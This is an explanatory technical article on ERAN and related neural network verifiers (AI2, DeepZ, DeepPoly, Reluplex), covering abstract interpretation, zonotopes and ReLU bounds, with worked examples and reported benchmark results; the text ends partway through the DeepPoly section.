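# ERAN and PRIMA: neural network verification by abstract interpretation, and its use as a baseline

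## Certifying a network before 2018

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, is an open-source program from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that tries to prove that a neural network behaves properly on every input in a region, such as every slightly altered copy of one photograph. It draws a simple geometric shape around all the inputs in the region and then computes, layer by layer, a shape that must contain everything the network can produce from them. This family of analyses began with AI2 and DeepZ in 2018, continued with DeepPoly, RefineZono and kPoly in 2019 and GPUPoly in 2021, and ends with PRIMA, which bounds several neurons jointly, whereas most of its predecessors bound each neuron separately. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) described the method in *PRIMA* and released its code as part of ERAN; the conference version followed in 2022.

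### The question a verifier answers

One can hope to prove that an ordinary program computes the right function. This is unrealistic for an image classifier because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in an image, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Researchers instead try to prove narrower properties that they can state mathematically.

A verification query consists of a network f, a region C of inputs, and a property P of the outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. Most of this literature is about local robustness, where C contains every input within a distance ε of a given input x₀, and P requires the network to give all of them the same class as x₀. Being within ε usually means that no single pixel changes by more than ε. To satisfy P, the network's output score for x₀'s class must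 be at least as high as every other class's score for all inputs in C.

The following network is small enough to check by hand, and it is still large enough to separate the methods in the ERAN family. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂

p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)

y = p + q

where ReLU(t) = max(0, t) is the rectified linear unit, a very common activation function: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5.

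The property is true. Since max(0, a) + max(0, b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, the output y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2 on the input square. The output is 0 at the origin and 2 wherever x₁ = 1, so its true range is [0, 2], which leaves a margin of 0.5. A verifier has to prove the property without this algebra, which has no counterpart in a network with thousands of neurons.

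### Why a failed attack is not a proof

The quick way to test such a property is to attack it by searching for an input that violates it. If the attack finds one, anyone can run the network on that input to confirm that the property fails. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds. Sampling a million points from the square above and finding no y over 2.5 would not rule out a larger y at the points in between.

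Several published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them) seemed to work against the attacks of their day but failed against new ones. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give this history as a reason for wanting proofs of robustness. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, take one image of a handwritten 8 and allow each of its 84 brightest pixels to become brighter. With 64-bit pixel values, this gives more than 10^1154 different images.

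A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which doesn't indicate whether the property holds. ERAN prints "Verified safe" when it has a proof, "Verified unsafe" when it has found a concrete counterexample, and "Failed" otherwise. The difference between complete and incomplete verifiers is smaller in practice, because people set time limits and a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown". Still, as Tjeng and colleagues note, users of a complete verifier can get more answers by giving it more time.

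### Exact answers by splitting into cases

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Once it is known which side each ReLU's input falls on, the whole network collapses into a linear function, and linear functions are easy to bound. The small network has two ReLUs and therefore four cases:

| Case | y in this case | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
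| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover the square and none reaches 2.5, so checking them proves the property exactly. But checking every case can become impractical for larger networks, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the best-known exact verifier of 2017, tries to avoid checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It builds on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, which keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs out-of-bounds values one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs an inconsistency by changing one of the two values, which may create a problem elsewhere.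 It splits the problem into a case where a ReLU is active and a case where it is inactive only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, and a ReLU whose input is shown to lie on one side of zero needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

The test case for Reluplex was a set of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and took up less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier certification work on the system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite number of tests cannot rule out a faulty advisory somewhere in a continuous input space. Reluplex could rule out some faults across such a space. It proved a property about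 the score given to the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower for 41 of the 45 networks, and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took a total of 394,517 seconds, nearly 110 hours, and about 1.5 million case splits. For another property, Reluplex found a real counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table.

These results are impressive for 2017, but the method can slow sharply as the region grows. On one input point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1, presumably because a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided. Better engineering cannot remove the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by showing how to build a network from any formula in 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some true-or-false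 assignment satisfies a list of three-way "or" clauses. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one of three 0/1 inputs is 1, and equals 0 otherwise, so one ReLU can represent one clause. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

### Linear programs, whole-number variables, and branch and bound

Three tools from optimisation recur throughout the later history of ERAN.

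Linear programming (LP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Solvers handle large problems efficiently, but a ReLU has a bend, so an LP can only enclose its graph in a larger region.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also allows variables that must be whole numbers, so it can describe the bend exactly with one variable z that is either 0 or 1. For the first ReLU of the small network, whose input a lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are p ≥ 0, p ≥ a, p ≤ 2z and p ≤ a + 2(1 − z). Setting z = 1 forces p = a, and setting z = 0 forces p = 0.

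Branch and bound computes a bound on the output over the whole region and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the region into parts and bounds each one, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex is a special case of this scheme, in which each split fixes a ReLU as active or inactive.

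The time such a search takes depends heavily on the bounds it starts from. Tjeng and colleagues call a ReLU unstable if the known bounds on its input allow both signs, and only unstable ReLUs need a 0/1 variable. In one experiment on an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and explored about two nodes of the search tree. With the same solver and network, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 nodes when they computed the starting bounds for all possible images instead of only those near the image in question, even without counting the initial work on those bounds. With good bounds, their method handled networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which the bounds had already shown to be stable. A fast method for computing bounds is therefore useful even when it fails to prove the property outright, because its bounds still shorten the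 exact search.

### Abstract interpretation

Computer scientists had been computing such bounds for ordinary software for forty years. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the theory, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. It runs a program once on a description of many possible values instead of many times on single values. If the description records only signs, a negative number times a negative number gives "positive", with no loss of precision, but a negative number plus a positive number gives "unknown". The second answer is vague but not wrong, and the theory consists largely of rules for keeping vague answers correct.

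Abstract interpretation of a neural network requires two things. The first is an abstract domain, the family of shapes that can be used to describe sets of values. The simplest domain is boxes, which give each neuron an interval. General polyhedra, which can be described by any list of linear inequalities, are far more precise but require far more computation. Zonotopes, the centrally symmetric shapes with which the ERAN family began, fall between the two. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the differences with four points in the plane. Their box around these points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five.

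The second ingredient is an abstract transformer for each layer, a rule that turns the shape before the layer into a shape after it. The rule must be sound, meaning that if x lies in the shape S before a layer f, then f(x) lies in the shape the rule produces from S. The shape it produces may be larger than the exact set of outputs.

If each transformer is sound, the whole analysis is sound. Let S₀ contain every input in the region, and let x be any one of these inputs. The first transformer produces a shape S₁ that contains f₁(x), because x is in S₀. The second produces S₂, which contains f₂(f₁(x)), because f₁(x) is in S₁. The same reasoning applies through the last layer, so the final shape contains the network's output for every input in the region. If every point of the final shape satisfies the property, every real output does too. A feed-forward network has no loops, so one pass from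 input to output is enough, whereas the analysis of ordinary programs needs a good deal of extra machinery to handle loops.

If part of the final shape violates the property, the network may still satisfy it, because the violating points may be ones that the transformers added rather than real outputs. The analysis cannot distinguish these cases, so this kind of verifier is incomplete.

### What intervals make of the example

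Interval analysis is abstract interpretation with boxes. Its transformers are ordinary arithmetic on end points: to add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends; to apply a ReLU, replace any negative end by zero. On the small network this gives:

| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a = x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b = x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| p = ReLU(a) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
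| q = ReLU(b) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y = p + q | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The bound of 4 is above 2.5, so the answer is "unknown", although the property is true.

The bounds in every row but the last are exact. Those for a and b are exact because the inputs vary independently, and interval arithmetic then gives the best possible bounds for a first layer. The final addition introduces the error. The sum could reach 4 only if p and q both equalled 2, but p = 2 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, while q = 2 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A box does not record that a and b depend on the same x₂, so it includes the combination a = 2, b = 2, which no input produces. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the already too wide bounds of the layer before, and Müller and colleagues warn that the error of methods that treat neurons separately can grow exponentially with depth.

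Branch and bound can tighten the interval bounds here. Cutting the square into two strips, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, lowers the bound on y from 4 to 3 in each. If each strip is halved again, then for x₂ between 0 and 0.5, a is at most 1.5 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 2.5. The other three strips have the same bound, which is just enough for a proof. This takes very little computation with two inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range only once would make about 10^236 boxes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits on ReLUs when the input has many dimensions, and modern branch-and-bound tools have followed this approach. AI2 instead uses a shape that keeps track of how a and b are related.

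## Zonotope analysis in 2018 with AI2 and DeepZ

AI2 uses a shape called the zonotope, which expresses every value in the network as a formula over one shared set of unknowns. AI2 could analyse convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support. Later in 2018, DeepZ replaced AI2's cumbersome treatment of the ReLU with a short formula that researchers still use.

### Affine forms and noise symbols

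A zonotope describes each value by an affine form, a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x̂ = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1].

The noise symbols are unknowns, unrelated to the radius ε of a robustness query, although the literature uses the same letter for both. The largest value of an affine form is c + |g₁| + … + |gₘ| and the smallest is c − |g₁| − … − |gₘ|, because each symbol can take any value in [−1, 1]. Several affine forms together describe a zonotope, which contains every point that some choice of values for the noise symbols produces. A symbol that occurs in two forms must take the same value in both, so the zonotope preserves dependencies between them.

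In the small network the inputs are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so

a = ε₁ + ε₂ and b = ε₁ − ε₂.

Each of these ranges over [−2, 2], as in the interval analysis. But the pair (a, b) now fills only a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the box. The impossible combination a = 2, b = 2 lies outside the diamond.

Zonotopes suit neural networks because they pass through affine layers without any error. If c is the vector of centres and G the matrix of weights, a zonotope is the set of all points c + Gε. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector v turns such a point into

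W(c + Gε) + v = (Wc + v) + (WG)ε,

which is again a centre plus weighted noise symbols. The equation holds for each choice of the symbols separately, so the new zonotope contains exactly the points that the layer produces from the old one. Convolutions are affine too. The input region also costs nothing: if every pixel may change by up to ε, each pixel gets its own noise symbol with weight ε. All the error in a zonotope analysis of a ReLU network therefore comes from its nonlinear steps, mainly the ReLUs themselves.

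The technique predates its use on neural networks, and *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) traces it to affine arithmetic, which Comba and Stolfi introduced in the 1990s to avoid a weakness of interval arithmetic. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2], while affine arithmetic represents x by a symbol ε₁ and computes ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) turned affine forms into a full abstract domain for numerical programs. A preliminary version of this domain, Taylor1+, became part of APRON, an open-source library of abstract domains. Fluctuat, an analyser for C and Ada programs that the French atomic energy commission has developed since 2001, uses the same kind of domain to study floating-point computations.

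These program analysers could already handle nonlinear operations. Suppose x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 2 + ε₁. Their product is 1 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₁², which is no longer an affine form. The last term lies in [0, 0.5], so the analyser replaces it with 0.25 + 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ is a new noise symbol. The result is sound but slightly too large, because it ignores the last term's dependence on ε₁. DeepZ handles a ReLU in much the same way.

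### How AI2 splits and joins at a ReLU

Gehr and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any abstract domain, so AI2 uses only operations that standard libraries such as APRON already provide. It treats a ReLU as a function with two cases, one on each side of zero. Max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, gets one case for every value that might be the largest. AI2 works through the ReLUs of a layer one at a time, and for each of them it

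1. intersects the zonotope with the half-space where the ReLU's input is at least zero, and separately with the half-space where it is negative (an operation called a meet);
2. leaves the first piece as it is and flattens the second by setting that coordinate to zero;
3. encloses both pieces in one new zonotope (a join).

The meet and the join both lose precision. The meet cuts a zonotope, which is centrally symmetric, into pieces that usually are not. AI2 therefore has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope, for example by narrowing the ranges of the noise symbols. For the join, Goubault and Putot describe how two zonotopes may have several minimal enclosing zonotopes instead of a single smallest one, so the implementation has to pick one.

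The diamond from the small network shows how much can depend on this choice. The condition a ≥ 0 means ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0, which still lets each symbol take any value in [−1, 1]. Narrowing the ranges therefore changes nothing, and both "halves" are the whole diamond. Setting a to 0 in the second half leaves the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). The diamond already contains this segment, so the diamond can serve as the join. Gehr and colleagues take the same shortcut in their worked example. The same thing happens for b, so the pair (p, q) ends up in the original diamond, and y = p + q = 2ε₁ lies in [−2, 2].

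This proves that y is at most 2.5, but only because the shapes happen to fit. A join that handles one coordinate at a time would discard the link between the neurons by giving p and q a new symbol each. It would then bound y by [−4, 4], which is worse than the interval result.

AI2 can also postpone the joins by keeping a set of zonotopes instead of a single one. Each ReLU may double the number of zonotopes, and without a limit this would become the full case split that makes exact verification slow. AI2 therefore caps the set at N zonotopes. When there are more than N, it joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. The running time grows only polynomially in N, so users can trade speed for precision by adjusting N.

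### What AI2 verified

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Gehr and colleagues picked ten images from each and allowed every pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ to become brighter, independently of the others. Six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085 gave 60 properties per dataset.

The largest convolutional network had about 53,000 neurons. AI2 finished each property within an hour on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and within a minute and a half on the MNIST one. On the MNIST convolutional network, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, where boxes proved none. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, zonotopes proved 43 of the 60 properties and boxes proved 11. On the CIFAR-10 version of that network, zonotopes proved 35 and boxes proved 25. General polyhedra should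 have been more precise than zonotopes, but they took several days even on the smallest networks.

Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The two tools proved roughly the same properties on networks of up to 600 neurons. On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 properties and Reluplex proved none. When the researchers removed the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had proved in minutes. Reluplex did find counterexamples to some properties of the nine-layer network, which AI2 cannot do.

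These results showed that incomplete verification could handle networks too large for the exact methods of the time. They are weaker evidence about how robust such networks are, because ten images is a small sample and the brightening region is fairly mild. It leaves every dark pixel fixed, whereas the usual region of radius ε lets every pixel change.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that moves an image along one direction, computed to make misclassification likely. The points on that path form a line segment, which is a zonotope with one noise symbol. For 20 MNIST images, the team searched for the longest segment on which AI2 could prove that the class stays the same. The average length was 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained on examples from a stronger, multi-step attack. Two defences that train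 against FGSM itself reached only 0.031 and 0.042.

A longer proved segment does not show whether the network is more robust or whether its robustness is just easier to prove.

### The DeepZ formula for a ReLU

AI2's join is slow, and it loses precision because it is a general operation that doesn't exploit the simple shape of the ReLU. Singh, Gehr and colleagues removed the join in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). Their analysis, DeepZ, never splits the zonotope and changes only the affine form of the neuron being processed.

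Let x be the input of a ReLU, and let l and u be the lower and upper bounds from its affine form. DeepZ represents the output exactly when l ≥ 0, as x, and when u ≤ 0, as 0. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and DeepZ approximates the output by λx plus a constant plus a new noise term. On a graph of output against input, this is a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two other sides of slope λ. The approximation is sound if the parallelogram contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

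Take a slope between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(x) − λx is smallest at the bend, where it is 0, so the lower side can be the line λx. The difference is largest at one of the two ends. It equals −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u, so the upper side has to be λx + h, where h is the larger of these two numbers. The area of the parallelogram is its height times its width, h(u − l). Since the width is fixed, the best slope is the one with the smallest h. Raising λ increases −λl and decreases (1 − λ)u, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

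−λl = (1 − λ)u, and therefore λ = u/(u − l).

This gives h = −ul/(u − l). (A slope below 0 or above 1 only makes the parallelogram taller.) The middle line runs half of h above the lower side, at an offset of μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and one new noise symbol covers the distance from there to either side. The rule for an unstable ReLU is then

ReLU(x) → λx + μ + με_new.

The area is −ul, twice that of the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the tightest convex shape around the graph. The triangle isn't a zonotope because it isn't centrally symmetric.

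The work per neuron is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and DeepZ can apply the rule to all the neurons of a layer in parallel. Singh and colleagues minimised one parallelogram at a time because minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, though a more natural aim, would have taken too much computation. DeepZ stores each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounds its ends outward, so that rounding errors in its arithmetic do not invalidate a proof.

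### DeepZ on the small network

Both ReLUs of the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The analysis runs as follows:

| Quantity | Affine form | DeepZ bound | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε₁ + ε₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b | ε₁ − ε₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| p | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| q | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
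| y | 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The upper bound on y falls from 4 to 3 because ε₂ cancels when DeepZ adds p and q. Individually, p and q have the same upper bound as before, so the improvement comes entirely from tracking the noise symbols they share. The lower bound gets worse, from 0 to −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The lower side of the parallelogram is the line λx, which is negative wherever x is negative and allows an output of −1 at x = −2.

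The least-area slope, λ = 0.5, gives the best upper bound on y in this example but a poor lower bound. If both ReLUs use a slope λ of at most 0.5, the bounds are −2λ and 4 − 2λ, so increasing λ lowers both equally. At λ = 0 the parallelogram is the interval box, and the result is again [0, 4]. Above 0.5 the upper bound becomes 6λ and rises steeply. An analyser could also run interval analysis and keep the better bound at each end, which gives [0, 3].

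The property requires y to be at most 2.5, so DeepZ still answers "unknown". A zonotope could prove the property, since the diamond from the AI2 calculation contains every pair (p, q) that the network can produce and has no point with p + q above 2. DeepZ doesn't find that diamond because it approximates p and q separately. It lets ε₃ and ε₄ both equal 1 at any input, although the real approximation errors of the two neurons depend on the same x₁ and x₂. DeepPoly, the next analysis in the family, gives each neuron two separate linear bounds instead of a parallelogram, but it also approximates the neurons one at a time.

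### Sigmoid and tanh

AI2 had no rule for the sigmoid or tanh, the smooth S-shaped activation functions. Singh and colleagues enclose them in parallelograms as well. For an S-shaped function f on [l, u], DeepZ uses the slope

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

and draws the lower side through the left end of the curve, (l, f(l)), and the upper side through the right end, (u, f(u)). The slope of an S-shaped curve rises up to some point and falls after it, so between l and u it is never below the smaller of the two end slopes. The curve therefore climbs at least as fast as both lines. It cannot drop below the line that starts at its left end or rise above the line that finishes at its right end. The output is λx + μ₁ + μ₂ε_new, with

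μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

For a sigmoid with an input x in [−2, 2], DeepZ approximates the output as about 0.5 + 0.105x + 0.171ε_new. Its range is [0.119, 0.881], the same as the sigmoid's true range on that interval. Singh and colleagues require the two ranges to match and choose the parallelogram of least area that meets this condition, so the lower bound of a single neuron stays exact, unlike with the ReLU. But the sigmoid is curved everywhere, so every sigmoid neuron whose input is not constant adds a noise symbol, whereas a stable ReLU adds none.

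### What DeepZ verified

The DeepZ tests used the usual region of radius ε around each of the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a time limit of ten minutes per run.

On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was clearly faster and more precise than AI2. It proved exactly as much as Fast-Lin, another verifier from 2018, and was up to 2.5 times faster. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab reports in the ERAN documentation that DeepZ and Fast-Lin were also equally precise on a second MNIST network. Their precision matches because both enclose an unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines. DeepZ's advantages over Fast-Lin were therefore its speed, its protection against rounding errors and its support for more types of network, since Fast-Lin handled only fully connected ReLU networks.

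The results on the largest networks were:

| Data | Network | Hidden units | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

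An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the range from black to white. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.006 is about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and DeepZ verified only half the properties at that radius. At 0.008 it verified 33%, according to the ERAN documentation. Running times rise with ε because a larger region makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that DeepZ must track through all later layers.

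DeepZ's results for smooth activations were mixed. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 hidden units and ε = 0.1, it proved 82% of the properties for the sigmoid version and 33% for the tanh version.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

All the networks in the table above were trained with DiffAI, a method from the same group. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) uses abstract interpretation during training as well as afterwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each training image. DiffAI instead passes a region around the image through the abstract transformers and computes the worst error that the final shape allows. The transformers are differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can reduce this worst-case error in the same way.

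The final shape is large if the network is sensitive to its input or if the transformers add many points that the network never produces. DiffAI penalises both, so it favours weights that make few ReLUs unstable or that limit the effect of their approximation errors on the output. The resulting networks are easier to verify with any method that approximates ReLUs in a similar way. DiffAI training probably also explains some of DeepZ's speed, since analysing almost 35,000 units in 5 seconds suggests that few of them needed a noise symbol.

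Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) doesn't have the same effect. It repeatedly attacks the network and trains on the altered images, which makes attacks harder but doesn't penalize large abstract shapes. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 ReLU network, Singh and colleagues found that PGD training hardly raised the share of properties that DeepZ could prove. But PGD training worked well on the fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, where DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04.

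So the figure of 88,500 hidden units is evidence about networks designed for verification, not ordinary networks of that size. Designing for verification can reduce accuracy. In the SRI Lab's benchmark list, the DiffAI-trained ConvBig classifies 929 of the first 1,000 MNIST test images correctly, while five much smaller undefended networks get between 947 and 980 right. The approach did scale to larger networks, however. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, and the SRI Lab distributes a DiffAI-trained version with about 967,000 units.

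### Zonotopes in 2026

Later verifiers overtook DeepZ on local robustness, but zonotopes remain useful for comparing two runs of a network, because subtracting two affine forms cancels the terms they share.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network assigns the same class to every pair of nearby inputs in the entire input space. No useful classifier can do this for every pair, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. They therefore require the same class only when the network is confident about one of the two inputs or, in a weaker version, about both.

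Running DeepZ twice and subtracting the results would give loose bounds on the difference between two outputs. If the small network runs twice on the same input, the two outputs are equal. But each run introduces its own symbols for the ReLU errors, so the difference comes out as 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₃′ + 0.5ε₄ − 0.5ε₄′, which ranges from −2 to 2. Athavale and colleagues use a third zonotope to bound the difference at each layer. For identical inputs, this zonotope would start at zero and stay there. For two inputs that may differ by up to ε, they give both the same main noise symbol and add a separate small symbol of weight ε/2 to each.

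Their tool, TwoSafe, splits the noise symbols into smaller ranges when a first pass fails. The previous method had handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the stricter property for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 1.4 seconds, at ε = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6. That network had been trained with a penalty that makes verification easier. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have fewer ReLUs, the same query timed out after two hours, and a query with a threshold of 0.7 took 6,742 seconds.

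Quantization stores a network's weights and intermediate values in a few bits each so that the network fits on small devices, and engineers want to know how far this can move the outputs. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) send one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtract one output zonotope from the other. They use the DeepZ rule for the original network's ReLUs. For the quantized network, they derive a similar rule that uses a single noise symbol to enclose both rounding and clamping.

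They also test constrained zonotopes, a technique they take from the verifier PyRAT. These add the conditions that a ReLU's output is at least zero and at least its input, which removes the part of the parallelogram that made DeepZ's lower bound too low. On the small network, this would raise the lower bound on y from −1 to 0 and leave the upper bound at 3. However, computing a bound then requires solving a linear program.

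Debbas and colleagues compared plain and constrained zonotopes with an older method based on polyhedra, on ten ACAS Xu networks at three bit widths. At the smallest input radius, about 0.012, the plain zonotope's error bounds had an average width of 2.3 and took a millisecond to compute. The constrained version reached 1.4 in 94 milliseconds, and the polyhedral method 8.5 in 422 milliseconds. At the largest radius, about 0.1, the polyhedral method gave the tightest bounds, with an average width of 435, compared with 706 for constrained zonotopes and 1,108 for plain ones.

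## Two linear bounds per neuron in DeepPoly, 2019 to 2021

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two lines that must be parallel because it uses zonotopes, whereas DeepPoly lets the lines have different slopes. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) found in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that DeepPoly usually proved more properties than DeepZ, and most of ERAN's later methods build on DeepPoly.

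### The DeepPoly domain

DeepPoly treats each hidden neuron as two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters the activation function and one for the value that comes out. It numbers all the variables in the network, starting from the inputs, and stores four things for each variable xᵢ:

- a linear lower bound, xᵢ ≥ c + w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁;
- a linear upper bound of the same form, with its own coefficients;
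- two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ, the ends of an interval that contains xᵢ.

The linear bounds of a variable can depend only on variables that come before it. Together, the linear bounds of all the variables describe a polyhedron. The interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] must contain every value of xᵢ that this polyhedron allows, so it adds no information. DeepPoly stores the interval for speed, so that it can apply the ReLU rule without recomputing the range of the input.

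A network with n variables has at most 2n linear bounds, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many inequalities. The analysis loses no precision at an affine layer, because both linear bounds are the weighted sum itself.

### The ReLU rule

Let x be the input of a ReLU, with interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, both bounds on the output are x, and if u ≤ 0, both are 0. If the ReLU is unstable, DeepPoly uses

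λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. As in DeepZ, the line λx is a safe lower bound for any λ between 0 and 1.

DeepPoly picks λ to minimise the area between the two lines, which is

½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

This expression is linear in λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If u ≤ −l, meaning that at least half of the neuron's input range is negative, DeepPoly uses the lower line 0, which matches the ReLU on negative inputs. Otherwise it uses the line x, which matches the ReLU on positive inputs.

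DeepZ uses the same upper line, but its lower line must also have slope u/(u − l). DeepPoly's region never has a larger area than DeepZ's parallelogram, and the areas are equal only when u = −l. But neither region contains the other. With λ = 0, for example, DeepPoly's region includes an output of 0 at x = u, which DeepZ's excludes, and DeepZ's region includes negative outputs at x = l, which DeepPoly's excludes.

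When λ = 1, the output's interval becomes [l, u]. Raising the lower end to 0 would still be correct for the network, but the interval would then exclude negative values that the linear lower bound x allows.

Using both lower lines would give the triangle, the tightest convex shape around the graph. Singh and colleagues rejected this because the number of bounds would grow exponentially. In the small network, p and q would each have two lower bounds, so y = p + q would have four: 0, a, b and a + b. A sum of k such neurons would have 2ᵏ. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, points out that a single lower line lets a verifier pass the bounds through the layers without solving a linear program.

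### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

For an S-shaped function on [l, u], DeepPoly by default uses the same two parallel lines as DeepZ, one through each end of the curve.

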